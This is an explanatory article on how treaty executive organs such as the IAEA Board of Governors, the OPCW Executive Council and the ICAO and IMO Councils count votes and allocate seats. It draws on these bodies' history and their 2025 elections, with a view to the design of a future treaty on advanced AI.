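# Voting thresholds and seat allocation in treaty executive organs

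## What executive organs decide and how their votes are counted

An executive organ is a treaty body of limited membership that acts for all the parties between their full meetings. The full meeting, or plenary, normally convenes once a year, which is too seldom to run an inspection system, so the parties hand much of the work to a council of a few dozen states. In several treaties this council also decides whether a member has broken the rules. That decision depends both on the evidence and on choices the drafters made long before the dispute, above all which states hold seats and what majority a decision requires. The drafters of a treaty on advanced AI would face the same choices, which the existing bodies for nuclear energy, chemical weapons, aviation and shipping have handled in several ways.

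### The parts of a treaty body

Besides the plenary and the executive organ, most of these organisations have a secretariat: a staff of international civil servants, including inspectors where the treaty provides for inspection. The secretariat gathers facts and has no vote. Four organisations have this structure:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material; its plenary is the General Conference and its executive organ is the 35-member Board of Governors.
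- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the treaty that bans those weapons, through a Conference of the States Parties and a 41-member Executive Council.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international air travel, and its Assembly elects a Council.
- The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets standards for international shipping, and its Assembly likewise elects a Council.

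Treaties differ on how far the plenary controls the smaller body. In the chemical weapons treaty, *Article VIII* makes the Conference the principal organ and the Executive Council responsible to it. The IAEA's Board is more independent. Under the Statute, the General Conference can discuss any matter and make recommendations to the Board, but it can decide only matters the Board refers to it, apart from reserved powers such as electing Board members and approving the budget. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board's composition, Mayhew (2026) counts this balance of responsibilities among the most controversial subjects in the negotiation of the Statute in the 1950s. Many of the states drafting it wanted the General Conference to rank higher.

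### From an inspector's report to a penalty

If IAEA inspectors find nuclear material that a state never declared, they report it to the Director General under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. The Director General, who heads the secretariat, must pass the report to the Board. Nobody votes at this stage. The Board then decides whether the report shows that the state has breached its treaty obligations. A formal decision that it has is called a finding of noncompliance, and the Board also calls on the state to remedy the breach immediately.

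The next decision is referral, which means reporting the finding to another body. The IAEA reports to all its members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The last decision is whether to impose penalties, a power that several bodies share. If the state fails to correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. Only the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights, which requires a persistent violation, a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority. The Security Council decides on sanctions, and each of its five permanent members holds a veto.

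One accusation can therefore pass through three bodies with three voting rules, since the Board itself makes findings by simple majority. In practice the Board has treated the finding and the referral as two decisions, although the Statute's wording that it "shall report" noncompliance suggests that they belong together. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material amounted to noncompliance, according to the resolution text reproduced in the Saudi Gazette. In the same resolution, it put off deciding when to report to the Security Council and what the report would contain. It adopted the referral some fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Even then the news agency UNB thought punitive action unlikely, because Russia and China could veto it.

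Under *Article VIII* of the chemical weapons treaty, the secretariat informs the Executive Council of doubts about compliance that it could not resolve with the state concerned. The Council consults that state and can ask it to act within a set time. If that is not enough, the Council can inform all parties or bring the matter, with recommendations, to the Conference, which can take measures against the state. The Council goes directly to the United Nations only in cases of "particular gravity and urgency". For decisions of substance, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, whereas the Conference needs two-thirds of the members that vote.

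Deciding on breach, referral and sanctions separately has some advantages. A government may be willing to declare a breach but still think sanctions premature, and a gap between finding and referral gives the accused state time to comply. Drafters can also set a lower threshold for the finding, which is closer to a question of fact, than for the penalty. However, separate steps cause delay, and each one gives the accused state's supporters another chance to stop the process.

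In a December 1977 legal memorandum on General Assembly procedure, the United Nations advised that members cannot read the rejection of a proposal as a positive decision in the opposite sense. If a treaty council follows the same reasoning, a failed motion to find a state noncompliant leaves the council without a decision. The state is not cleared, and the sponsors can try again when the rules allow.

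### Majorities and abstentions

A simple majority is more than half. A qualified majority is anything more demanding, such as two-thirds, or a majority that must also meet a second condition. Most European Union laws pass by a majority of the latter kind. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population, must vote in favour.

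The number of votes a fraction requires depends on which members are counted. Many treaties count only members "present and voting". The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* for the General Assembly define these as members that vote yes or no, so abstentions are not counted, and the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* use the same definition. The alternative is to count the full membership. *How does the Council vote?*, published by the Council of the European Union, gives the Council's simple majority as 14 of the 27 member states, however many abstain.

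How votes are counted matters when, for example, a ten-member council considers a motion to find a state in noncompliance, and 5 members vote yes, 2 vote no and 3 abstain.

| Rule | What the motion needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of those present and voting | 4 of 7 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of those present and voting | 5 of 7 | Passes |
| Majority of all members | 6 of 10 | Fails |
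| Two-thirds of all members | 7 of 10 | Fails |
| Unanimity | No votes against | Fails |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails if either opponent objects |

The motion here meets the two-thirds rule but fails the rule requiring a majority of all members, even though two-thirds is the larger fraction. Let Y be the number of yes votes, N the number of no votes and M the total membership. Among those present and voting, a simple majority requires Y > N, and two-thirds requires Y ≥ 2N. A majority of all members requires Y > M/2. Because N does not appear in that last condition, a no vote and an abstention have the same effect under it.

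This changes the effect of abstaining for a government that would rather not take sides. If the council counts only members present and voting, three abstainers leave the decision to the other seven, but if it counts all members, the same three defeat the motion without having to defend a no vote. In the two-thirds case, one of the abstainers could also defeat the motion by voting no, because the count would become 5 to 3 and the motion would need six votes.

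Absence, unlike abstention, can prevent a valid decision by leaving a body without a quorum, the minimum attendance required. The IAEA Board's quorum is two-thirds of its members. Under the same rule, seven members of the invented council must attend. If the three abstainers leave, the remaining seven can still decide, but if an opponent leaves with them, they cannot. A quorum does little to limit the effect of abstentions. If seven members are present and six abstain, a single yes vote carries a motion under a present-and-voting rule. This extreme case explains why some drafters prefer to count all members.

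The 1977 memorandum by the United Nations gives another reason for counting the full membership. The General Assembly's rules use this count for certain decisions that members take by correspondence. Without a meeting there is no quorum to check, so the total membership is the only basis left for the count. That reasoning cannot explain the rule in the OPCW's Executive Council, which meets and still counts all 41 members. At least 28 of them must vote for any decision of substance.

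Unpaid dues complicate both methods. At the IAEA and the OPCW, a member that owes two years' contributions or more loses its vote unless the plenary makes an exception. UNB reported that one member of the IAEA Board could not vote on the Iran referral of September 2026 for this reason. A present-and-voting rule leaves such a member out of the count, but under the OPCW Council's rule, read literally, the state is still one of "all its members", so its missing vote has the same effect as a vote against the motion.

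Members can also argue over which majority applies. In the General Assembly and the IAEA Board, a simple majority can add new categories of question to the list requiring a two-thirds vote. By contrast, if members of the OPCW's Executive Council disagree on whether a question is one of substance or procedure, it counts as substance unless two-thirds of all members decide otherwise, so a bare majority cannot relabel a contested finding as procedural to pass it more easily.

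### Blocking minorities, vetoes and consensus

A blocking minority is the smallest group of members that can stop a decision. In the invented council, five members can block a majority of all members, and four can block two-thirds of all members, by withholding their support. When only members present and voting count, the number depends on turnout. Against five yes votes, five no votes defeat a simple majority (a tie fails under the IAEA Board's rules) and three defeat a two-thirds majority. Treaties can also set a minimum size for the blocking group. In the EU it must include at least four states, so three populous states cannot stop a law by themselves. If only three vote against, the Council of the European Union counts the majority as reached even when the other 24 represent less than 65 per cent of the population.

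When a single member is enough to form a blocking minority, that member has a veto. A treaty can give a veto to named states, as the United Nations Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council, or to every member by requiring unanimity. Unanimity does not always require everyone to vote yes. When the Council of the European Union decides by unanimity on foreign policy and other sensitive subjects, an abstention does not prevent a decision. If the two opponents in the invented council abstained instead, the result would be 5 to 0 with 5 abstentions. The motion would then pass under this kind of unanimity but still fail under a majority of all members.

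Consensus is adoption without a vote because no member formally objects. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, Ebo and Prizeman (2026) distinguish it from unanimity because a state can join a consensus without agreeing with every part of the text. The state can record reservations or dissociate itself from particular paragraphs without blocking the rest. Asking for a vote counts as an objection. Critics say the consensus rule amounts to a veto. Mexico made that complaint in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2024, and Ebo and Prizeman describe growing frustration among states about it.

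When decisions require consensus, one state can block any of them if the rules provide no alternative after an objection. In the OPCW's Conference, if consensus fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring the parties together. After that, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. An objector can therefore force a day's delay and a public count, but cannot block the decision alone.

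### Seats, and the order of the design choices

These voting rules apply to whichever states hold seats on the executive organ, and states get those seats in two main ways. The plenary fills elected seats by vote, often under a regional quota. Designated seats go to states for their technical or economic standing, without a plenary vote. Mayhew notes that the IAEA's Board has had both kinds throughout its history. The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology for one year, and the General Conference elects 22 others for two years. An elected member cannot stand for the same kind of seat in the following term. The Statute sets no such limit on designated members, so a leading nuclear state can stay on the Board indefinitely.

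The chemical weapons treaty uses the word "designated" in a different sense, which causes some confusion. The states of each region designate their candidates and the Conference elects them, so every seat on the Executive Council is an elected seat in the sense used above. Technical standing still matters, because some of the seats in each region's quota go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industries.

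The drafters of a new council would have to make six choices, roughly in this order:

1. They fix the size of the council. More seats allow wider representation but also raise the number of votes that a count against all members takes. A mistake is hard to undo: IAEA members approved an enlargement from 35 to 43 seats in 1999, and as the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* explains, it cannot take effect until two-thirds of all members accept it. It was still not in force in 2026.
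2. They decide whether to reserve seats for the states most advanced in the technology, and who judges which states those are.
3. They divide the remaining seats among regions, or leave them to open election.
4. They set the threshold, which means choosing both the fraction and the membership it applies to, and they decide whether findings, referrals and penalties should share one rule.
5. They settle the position of the accused state when it has a seat itself. If the accused is one of the two opponents in the invented council, and the rules remove it from the membership count as well as from the vote, five yes votes out of nine members are a majority and the failed motion passes. If the rules only take away its vote, the motion still needs six.
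6. They choose the link to enforcement: whether the council can impose penalties itself, must recommend them to the plenary, or has to send its finding to a body where some states hold a veto.

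## Reserving seats for the technologically most advanced states: the IAEA Board

The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the Board decides which states qualify. The arrangement dates from the first Board in 1957, and members have argued ever since about how to measure technological standing and whether it should earn a state a seat.

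### How the Board designates its members

Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board first chooses the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of source materials (uranium and thorium). It then adds the most advanced member from each of these eight areas that has none of the ten: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. The Board must make these choices at least sixty days before the annual General Conference, and the one-year terms begin when that session closes.

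The Board has ten designated seats for the leading states, plus one for each of the eight areas that none of the ten come from. In practice the ten come from five areas, so the other three areas bring the total to thirteen, a number the Statute does not mention. A Moroccan proposal reproduced in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) lists four designated members for Western Europe, two each for North America and the Far East, and one for each of the other five areas.

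Oddly, the Board can shrink as the technology spreads. Suppose Latin America has no state among the leading ten, and one of its members then overtakes a Western European state to enter the ten. k rises to six, and Latin America no longer needs an additional seat. The overtaken state does not get an additional seat, because Western Europe still has other members among the ten. The Board then has twelve designated members. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, pointed out the same effect in the original Statute, which started from five leading states instead of ten.

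### The bargain of 1955–56

Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked for the American side in the negotiations, describe two simpler schemes that the negotiators rejected. The first, weighted voting based on contributions, failed largely because contributions came in different materials that were hard to value against each other. The second was permanent seats for the leading atomic powers, which the negotiators gave up because they could not develop criteria that would hold over the long term.

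The draft that the United States circulated in August 1955 proposed a Board of 16 with three categories of seat. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five to other principal producers and contributors of nuclear material. The General Conference would elect the remaining six. According to Mayhew, Israel commented that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

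Most members of the twelve-state working group that revised the draft in 1956 agreed to reserve seats for the leading contributors. Reserving seats for uranium producers was more contentious. Belgium, then one of the main producers, argued that they were entitled to seats because there would be no Agency without them. Burma feared a monopoly by a few countries, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. India's delegate expected the industrially advanced countries to dominate the Board and warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

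These objections had some effect. The group's final draft enlarged the Board to 23, with ten elected members, and cut the producers' category from five seats to three. The group also adopted a version of India's proposed list of eight geographical areas. The additional seats went mainly to states without nuclear technology, which Bechhoefer and Stein saw as diluting the influence of the atomic powers.

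The main criterion for a reserved seat also changed, from a member's importance as a contributor to how advanced it was in the technology. The original case for reserving seats was that a few states would supply most of the Agency's material. Bechhoefer and Stein noted that under the final text the top five could in effect claim permanent membership for as long as they kept their technical lead, whether or not they contributed anything.

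At the conference that adopted the Statute in autumn 1956, the Philippines proposed making the three seats for producers and suppliers of assistance elective, but did not press for a vote. The negotiating states defended their formula as a compromise that nobody could safely reopen, and the conference approved Article VI by 71 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The critics won a promise that the General Conference would take up a general review of the Statute, including the producers' seats, at its fifth annual session. By then, many more countries might be mining uranium or thorium on a large scale.

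### From 23 seats to 35

On the first Board, the five "most advanced" members were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan held the seats for regions that the five did not represent. Czechoslovakia and Portugal sat as uranium producers and Sweden as a supplier of technical assistance. The producers' seats rotated among Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and no state could hold one for two years running.

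| Board | Most advanced overall | Most advanced in an area not covered | Producers and supplier of assistance | Elected | Total | Designated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| Since 1984 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 22 | 35 | 37% |

The producers lost their category in 1973, when an amendment changing the Board's composition took effect. States had begun signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1968. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, and many of them now wanted a larger role in running the Agency. The General Conference approved the amendment in 1970 by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. It abolished the three special seats, raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine and roughly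 doubled the elected seats. Poland objected that Western Europe would gain two more permanent seats. West Germany and Italy were indeed both among the designated members when the amendment took effect.

Even so, the balance of the Board had changed. In 1957 the designated members could have carried a simple-majority vote without any elected member. They now have 13 of the 35 votes, which is too few to pass or defeat a finding of noncompliance if every member votes. They can still block a budget if they act together, because a budget requires two-thirds of those voting and 12 votes can defeat it when all 35 members vote. In 1985 Belgium supported a plan for 44 seats partly because it preserved this "blocking third", without which Belgium thought no revision had any chance.

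### Attempts to measure "most advanced"

The Statute does not define "most advanced", and members have never agreed on binding criteria. In 1969 Belgium proposed basing membership largely on nuclear activity, with three categories of seat that depended on installed nuclear generating capacity, fuel-cycle activity (the chain from mining uranium to managing spent fuel), and a state's wider interests in nuclear technology or contribution to it. Pakistan argued in the same debate that only states with nuclear weapons could claim permanent seats, if there were to be any. The 1970 amendment included neither idea.

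Spain proposed a more mechanical rule in 1982. The number of designated and elected seats would equal the Agency's membership divided by an agreed factor, the same for all areas, plus one designated seat. The designated seats would go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, based on figures the Agency had verified. Anyone could have checked the ranking, and the Board would have grown automatically as states joined.

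The formula's obvious weakness was that generating capacity measures little besides power stations. A country can import many reactors without being able to design one, or do advanced research while having few reactors. Political objections were probably more damaging. By 1985 Spain's plan gave Western Europe seven designated seats, up from four. Developing countries largely ignored the proposal at first because they wanted more elected seats. Later, some African and Asian delegations called it a step in the right direction, but Chile complained that it would reduce Latin America's relative representation, and the Soviet Union saw no justification for such a radical change.

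In 1988, a working group compared six ways of apportioning Board seats. Two measured representation (the number of member states in each area and the area's population), three measured nuclear activity (power development, research capability and production of source material), and one used assessed financial contributions. The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor as the 'touchstone'" for the ideal Board. This is unsurprising because the factors measure different things. Population, for example, may show how many people a council represents, but not how much nuclear expertise a government has.

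Several measures can also be combined in one score. The 1995 IAEA document reproduces a 1989 scheme for this by three experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, who adapted it from a 1977 assessment. Each state receives a mark of up to 7 on each item, and the evaluator multiplies the mark by the item's weight.

| Item | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear energy production and industrial capability | 7 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 |
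| Nuclear safety and radiation protection | 5 |
| Nuclear research | 5 |
| Contribution to international collaboration | 3 |
| Other applications, such as medicine and agriculture | 3 |
| Production of natural uranium | 1 |

The weights add up to 31, so a perfect score is 217. Uranium production can contribute at most 7 of those points, or about 3 per cent, even though it is the only activity that Article VI.A.1 names. Belgium, which had once claimed seats for uranium producers as of right, drew attention to the scheme in 1995.

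The choice of weights can easily decide a close contest. Suppose that state A scores 7 for energy production and 3 for research, state B scores 4 and 7, and their other marks are equal. Under the 1989 weights, A has 64 points on these two items and B has 63. If energy production had a weight of 5, the same as research, A would have 50 and B 55. The three experts seem to have been aware of the problem, since they advised in their guidelines that states with only minor differences in total marks be treated as essentially equal. This is sensible, but it means the scheme cannot be used to choose between two close rivals for one seat.

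The Philippines proposed its own list in 1995, with ten criteria for nuclear infrastructure and three for a state's record as an IAEA member. The list left out the ability to build nuclear weapons, on the ground that the IAEA is concerned with peaceful uses. In a covering letter, the Philippine representative also said that only states in the NPT or a comparable regime should sit on the Board. That condition would probably have excluded India, which held a designated seat on the first Board and has never joined the treaty.

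The consultative group that received both papers could not agree on any of the criteria. It decided to keep, for the time being, the practice of designating members in alphabetical order, so the Board does not have to publish a ranking. Mayhew found that the first General Conference was the only one at which the Board stated which members had qualified as global leaders and which as leaders of their areas.

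An expert group open to all members continued working until 1997 and made more progress. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) lists the group's criteria under seven headings, from reactors to non-proliferation, with several dozen indicators. The experts marked some indicators as countable, such as the number of power reactors. They thought they could assess others, such as the ability to design a reactor, with a yes or no or some kind of grade, but that a few, including commitment to nuclear disarmament, would be difficult to evaluate at all. Even the countable indicators could favour different states. The list includes total generating capacity, capacity per head and the nuclear share of electricity, and a large country with many reactors could lead on the first while a small one led on the other two.

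There was "a fair measure of support" for the list, but the group could not agree on weights or on whether to include financial contributions and non-proliferation commitments. If "most advanced" refers only to technology, a state that breaks its non-proliferation commitments keeps its claim to a seat on the Board that will judge its compliance. Counting compliance as well would require the Board to assess its own members' conduct every year before it could designate anyone.

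The Chairman of the Board thought agreement on weights was not absolutely necessary and "perhaps" not even possible. He suggested using the list as a guideline, abolishing the global category and giving each area a fixed number of designated seats, 17 in all. The Board would then have had to compare states only with others in their area, and the total would no longer have depended on which areas the ten most advanced states were in. His proposal was part of a package that also covered elected seats and the membership of the areas, which failed within months. The enlargement that members approved in 1999, which is still not in force, would raise the number of designated seats to 18.

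### China's seat in 1984

During these disputes, members added a designated seat for the People's Republic of China, which was joining the Agency and whose nuclear programme entitled it to designation under Article VI.A.1. In June 1984 the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend raising the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten. The General Conference approved the amendment that year. It did not enter into force until 1990, but Mayhew records that China has held a designated seat since 1984.

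By then, African and Asian members had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. They had cut their request from five seats to two and still failed to get agreement. The new designated seat probably succeeded where their request failed because everyone could identify its beneficiary and no sitting member had to make way for it. More elected seats for Africa and Asia would have changed the balance between the areas, and other areas were likely to ask for compensation. Pakistan said that refusing a modest increase had brought the Board to the point of considering a much bigger one. Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen the matter of elected seats so soon after the Board had made room for China.

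### What designation protects

A designated state does not need to be popular with the plenary. Russia has lost elections to other treaty councils, but in 2025 it kept its designated seat on the Board despite the European Union's objection. Article VI.A.1 contains no test of conduct, so a government that wants to remove a nuclear power from the Board has to argue that the state's technology is not advanced enough, which is very hard to show for Russia.

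Apartheid South Africa relied on the same reading of the text. It had held a designated seat on the first Board and again in 1963 and 1973. In September 1976 the General Conference adopted *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 1976), a resolution recalling that the United Nations had condemned apartheid as a crime against humanity. South Africa replied the same day, in *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (IAEA, 1976), that the Board had an "absolutely clear" mandate to designate the most advanced members.

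That was a fair reading of the criterion, but the protection is weaker than it looks because the Board decides on designations by a simple majority of those voting. If a majority wants to exclude the state that holds an area's only designated seat, it can judge another member of that area to be more advanced, and without agreed criteria the excluded state would find it hard to prove the judgement wrong. A state well inside the leading ten is safer, because to remove it the Board would have to rank it below at least ten others and below another state in its area. South Africa was a designated member when it finished a year as chair of the Board in 2017, long after apartheid had ended, according to MyPressportal's *South Africa successfully concludes its term as Chair* (2017). The country's foreign ministry, DIRCO, attributes its position as Africa's only designated member to its advanced nuclear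 infrastructure in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

### Expertise, buy-in and the charge of self-perpetuation

The first of the two main arguments for reserving seats in this way is that a Board that judges nuclear programmes needs the expertise of members that run them. In 1969 Italy described the original Statute as combining geographical representation with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously", an account that India welcomed. Designated members do have the advantage of continuity because, unlike elected ones, they can build up experience for decades. However, the secretariat does the inspecting and the technical analysis, and elected members can also employ nuclear physicists. The IAEA's record does not show that designated members judge evidence better than elected ones.

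The buy-in argument seems stronger. An agency that depends on a few states for material, money and technical help has good reason to keep them involved, and those states are less likely to accept inspection decisions from a council they might be voted off. But the Statute requires nothing from them in exchange. The 1989 scoring scheme credited voluntary contributions and help with safeguards, but members never made it binding.

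Opponents object to the principle as well as the results. The Philippines argued in 1988 that an organisation open to all states could not justify different classes of membership on its Board. From 2015 Iran complained of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states, which in its view left the more representative General Conference subordinate to the Board. Iran had its own reasons to dislike the Board, but the United States itself had remarked in 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

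The membership lists largely support the complaint. The ten states that qualified in 1957 as most advanced, globally or in their area, were all designated members in 1973 as well. Argentina did hold Latin America's designated seat in 1963, between two periods when Brazil held it, and West Germany, Italy and China joined later. But most of the newcomers took seats that members had added for the most advanced states, so they didn't displace anyone.

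"Self-perpetuating" is less accurate as a description of the procedure, because the whole outgoing Board, including its 22 elected members, makes the designations. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated states need at least five votes from elected members to confirm themselves, and the elected members could outvote them. To replace a designated state, the elected members would still need a defensible claim that another state was more advanced, and forty years of work on criteria have produced no agreed way to support such a claim.

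## Seats by function: aviation, shipping and labour

The aviation and shipping organisations also reserve seats for the states that matter most in their field, but their plenaries fill these seats by secret ballot. A state's importance in the field therefore does not guarantee it a seat, and Russia has repeatedly failed to win enough votes at either organisation since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, works more like the IAEA. Its council decides which states count as industrially important, and those states hold seats without election.

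### Three categories on each council

Article 50(b) of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, requires the Assembly to give "adequate representation" to three kinds of state. ICAO's *Supporting documentation for the election of four additional Member States* (2026) explains that the Assembly decides before each election how many seats each kind can fill. The IMO's treaty itself fixes the numbers, and InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026), a briefing for ship managers, lists them. The planned division for the 2025 elections was as follows.

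| | ICAO Council (36 seats) | IMO Council (40 seats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading operators | Part One: states "of chief importance in air transport" (11) | Category (a): states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services (10) |
| Other major participants | Part Two: states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation (12) | Category (b): other states with the largest interest in international seaborne trade (10) |
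| Geography | Part Three: states whose election gives every major geographic area a member (13) | Category (c): states with special interests in maritime transport or navigation, whose election does the same (20) |

Neither treaty specifies how to measure importance or interest. A candidate for the ICAO Council chooses which category to stand in, and the rules include no check on whether it qualifies. The shipping categories are defined just as loosely. Category (a) includes Liberia and Panama, which register large fleets that mostly belong to foreign companies, alongside Greece and Japan, whose own companies control many ships. Denmark is home to the container line Maersk, yet it stood in category (c) and lost, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Denmark was not re-elected to the Council* (2025).

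In ICAO's early decades, states competed for places in the top category, Part One. Fifteen stood for eight places in 1956, among them the Philippines and Venezuela. But from 1977 to 2001 the same ten states were the only candidates for the ten places, with Russia taking over from the Soviet Union. The Assembly added an eleventh place in 2004, and China, which had stood in Part Two from 1974 into the 1990s, became the eleventh candidate. With only as many candidates as places, these elections worked much like the IAEA's designations.

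### The ICAO election of 2025

Under ICAO's rules of procedure, a state that wants to stand in Part One or Part Two has 48 hours from the opening of the session to notify the Secretary General. It enters both parts unless it opts out of one, so a state that loses in Part One can stand again immediately in Part Two. The Assembly then allows about two days for new candidacies before Part Three, which is open to any state that has not yet won a seat.

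In each part, a member can vote for up to as many candidates as there are seats. A candidate needs the votes of a majority of the states that submit a ballot, and if more candidates reach that majority than there are seats, those with the most votes win. Because a ballot counts towards the total whichever names are on it, omitting a candidate has the same effect as voting against it, much as an abstention does under a majority of all members. When there are exactly as many candidates as seats, the election amounts to a separate yes-or-no vote on each state.

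In Part One of the ICAO Council election on 27 September 2025, eleven states stood for eleven seats. ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026) record that 184 of the 193 members voted, so a candidate needed 93 votes. Six of the other nine had lost their votes over unpaid contributions. Ten candidates won seats, with totals ranging from 154 votes for the United Kingdom to 167 for Brazil. Russia received 87 and lost, then stood in the other two parts and lost both.

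| Part | Seats | Candidates | Votes needed | Lowest winner | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 11 | 11 | 93 | United Kingdom, 154 | 87 |
| Two | 12 | 13 | 93 | Argentina, 150 | 62 |
| Three | 14 | 15 | 92 | Belize, 139 | 63 |

Russia lost 25 votes between Part One and Part Two. Some governments may have accepted its importance in air transport but not its contribution to navigation facilities. A simpler explanation is that members could vote for all eleven candidates in Part One, whereas in Part Two each member had twelve votes for thirteen candidates and had to leave out at least one. Because the ballot was secret, the figures cannot show which explanation is right.

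Between the first two votes, Russia, which was only six votes short, asked for another ballot on the empty seat. Rule 60 seemed to support the request. Under that rule, when fewer candidates reach a majority than there are places, "there shall be another ballot", limited to the unsuccessful candidates. ICAO's legal director advised that the rule did not apply because it refers to unsuccessful "Contracting States" in the plural, and here there was only one. He added that the Assembly had set a maximum number of seats for Part One, so it did not have to fill all eleven.

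The argument based on the plural looks weak, because the rule is evidently meant to fill the remaining places. The advice had a loose precedent. In the same situation in 2022, the Assembly refused a second ballot but declared that its handling of the empty seat would not bind later sessions. The President followed the advice again, Russia appealed, and a majority upheld his ruling by a show of hands.

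Russia next proposed moving the empty seat to Part Two. The legal director replied that this would mean suspending several rules and reopening the list of candidates, because other states might have stood if they had known about the extra seat. Russia lost a second appeal. Eritrea's delegate complained that the procedure marginalised states active in aviation. The British delegate said the Assembly had made its decision on Russia and should respect it. After Part Two, the Assembly moved the seat to Part Three, as it had in 2022.

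So a seat meant for a state of chief importance in air transport became a geographic one. The dispute also shows how much power elections give the plenary's majority. The members that had denied Russia a seat could also decide what the election rules meant, and Russia could not appeal to anyone else at the meeting.

### The IMO election of 2025

The IMO Assembly elects its whole Council every two years, also by secret ballot. In November 2025, the winners in category (a) were China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Liberia, Norway, Panama, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Ships & Ports' *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat*, they received between 141 and 154 votes, and Russia came last with 87. In category (b), eleven states stood for ten seats and Argentina lost. India won 154 of the 169 valid votes, according to The Week's *India re-elected to IMO Council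 for 2026-27* (2025).

Russia received 87 votes in both elections that autumn but lost for different reasons. At the IMO it came last of eleven candidates for ten seats, so it would have lost whatever majority the rules required. If about as many states voted in category (a) as in category (b), 87 was slightly more than half. At ICAO, slightly more than half would have given Russia the eleventh seat. Drafters could therefore protect a leading state from a close defeat by providing as many seats as there are plausible candidates, but only if the state can still get a majority.

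### Importance and conduct

These were Russia's third and fourth defeats. In 2022 it received 80 of the 86 votes it needed in Part One of the ICAO election, FlightGlobal reported. In 2023 it lost its category (a) seat at the IMO for the 2024–25 term, its first exclusion in living memory according to World Ports' *Russia fails in bid to return to IMO's top table*.

Russia's opponents campaigned mainly on its conduct. In a statement carried by MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025), the British transport department said that Britain had worked to keep Russia off the IMO Council and cited violations of international law, including at sea. Ukraine's infrastructure ministry accused Russia of flying aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates and of interfering with navigation systems, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ відмовилася від балотування до Ради ІСАО*. Russia denies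 the charges about navigation signals, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025).

Aviation treaties regulate matters such as interference with navigation and uncertified aircraft, so the plenary can penalise a state for an alleged breach without any finding of noncompliance. Supporters can argue that a state accused of serious breaches should not help to run the organisation, and that the plenary is the right body to decide this because every member has a vote there. But members do not have to weigh evidence or give reasons. They may also vote against a state over something the treaty does not cover, such as a war, and many probably did so.

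Elections also weaken the argument that reserved seats secure buy-in. Russia has lost its place in decisions about rules that its airlines and ships must still follow, and it is hard to find a gain in compliance that offsets this loss. Three years after its first defeat, Russia still faced condemnation by the ICAO Council over satellite navigation, The Herald reported.

Other leading states face a smaller risk of exclusion than Russia's record suggests. To keep a candidate out of Part One in 2025, at least 92 of the 184 voting states had to omit it. The United States received 156 votes and China 165 in the same ballot, despite their rivalry. A hostile bloc of fifty or sixty states could not have excluded either of them. Excluding Russia took a major war and a sustained campaign, and 87 states still voted for it.

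### Industrial importance at the ILO

The ILO's executive organ, the Governing Body, includes employers and workers as well as governments. Article 7 of the ILO Constitution gives governments 28 of the 56 seats and the other two groups 14 each. Ten of the government seats go to the states "of chief industrial importance". Government delegates to the annual Conference, the ILO's plenary, elect the other 18, but delegates from those ten states do not vote.

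The Governing Body decides which ten states qualify, but the ILO's treaty requires an impartial committee to consider the question first. The treaty also lets a state that disagrees appeal to the Conference, although the list stands until the Conference rules.

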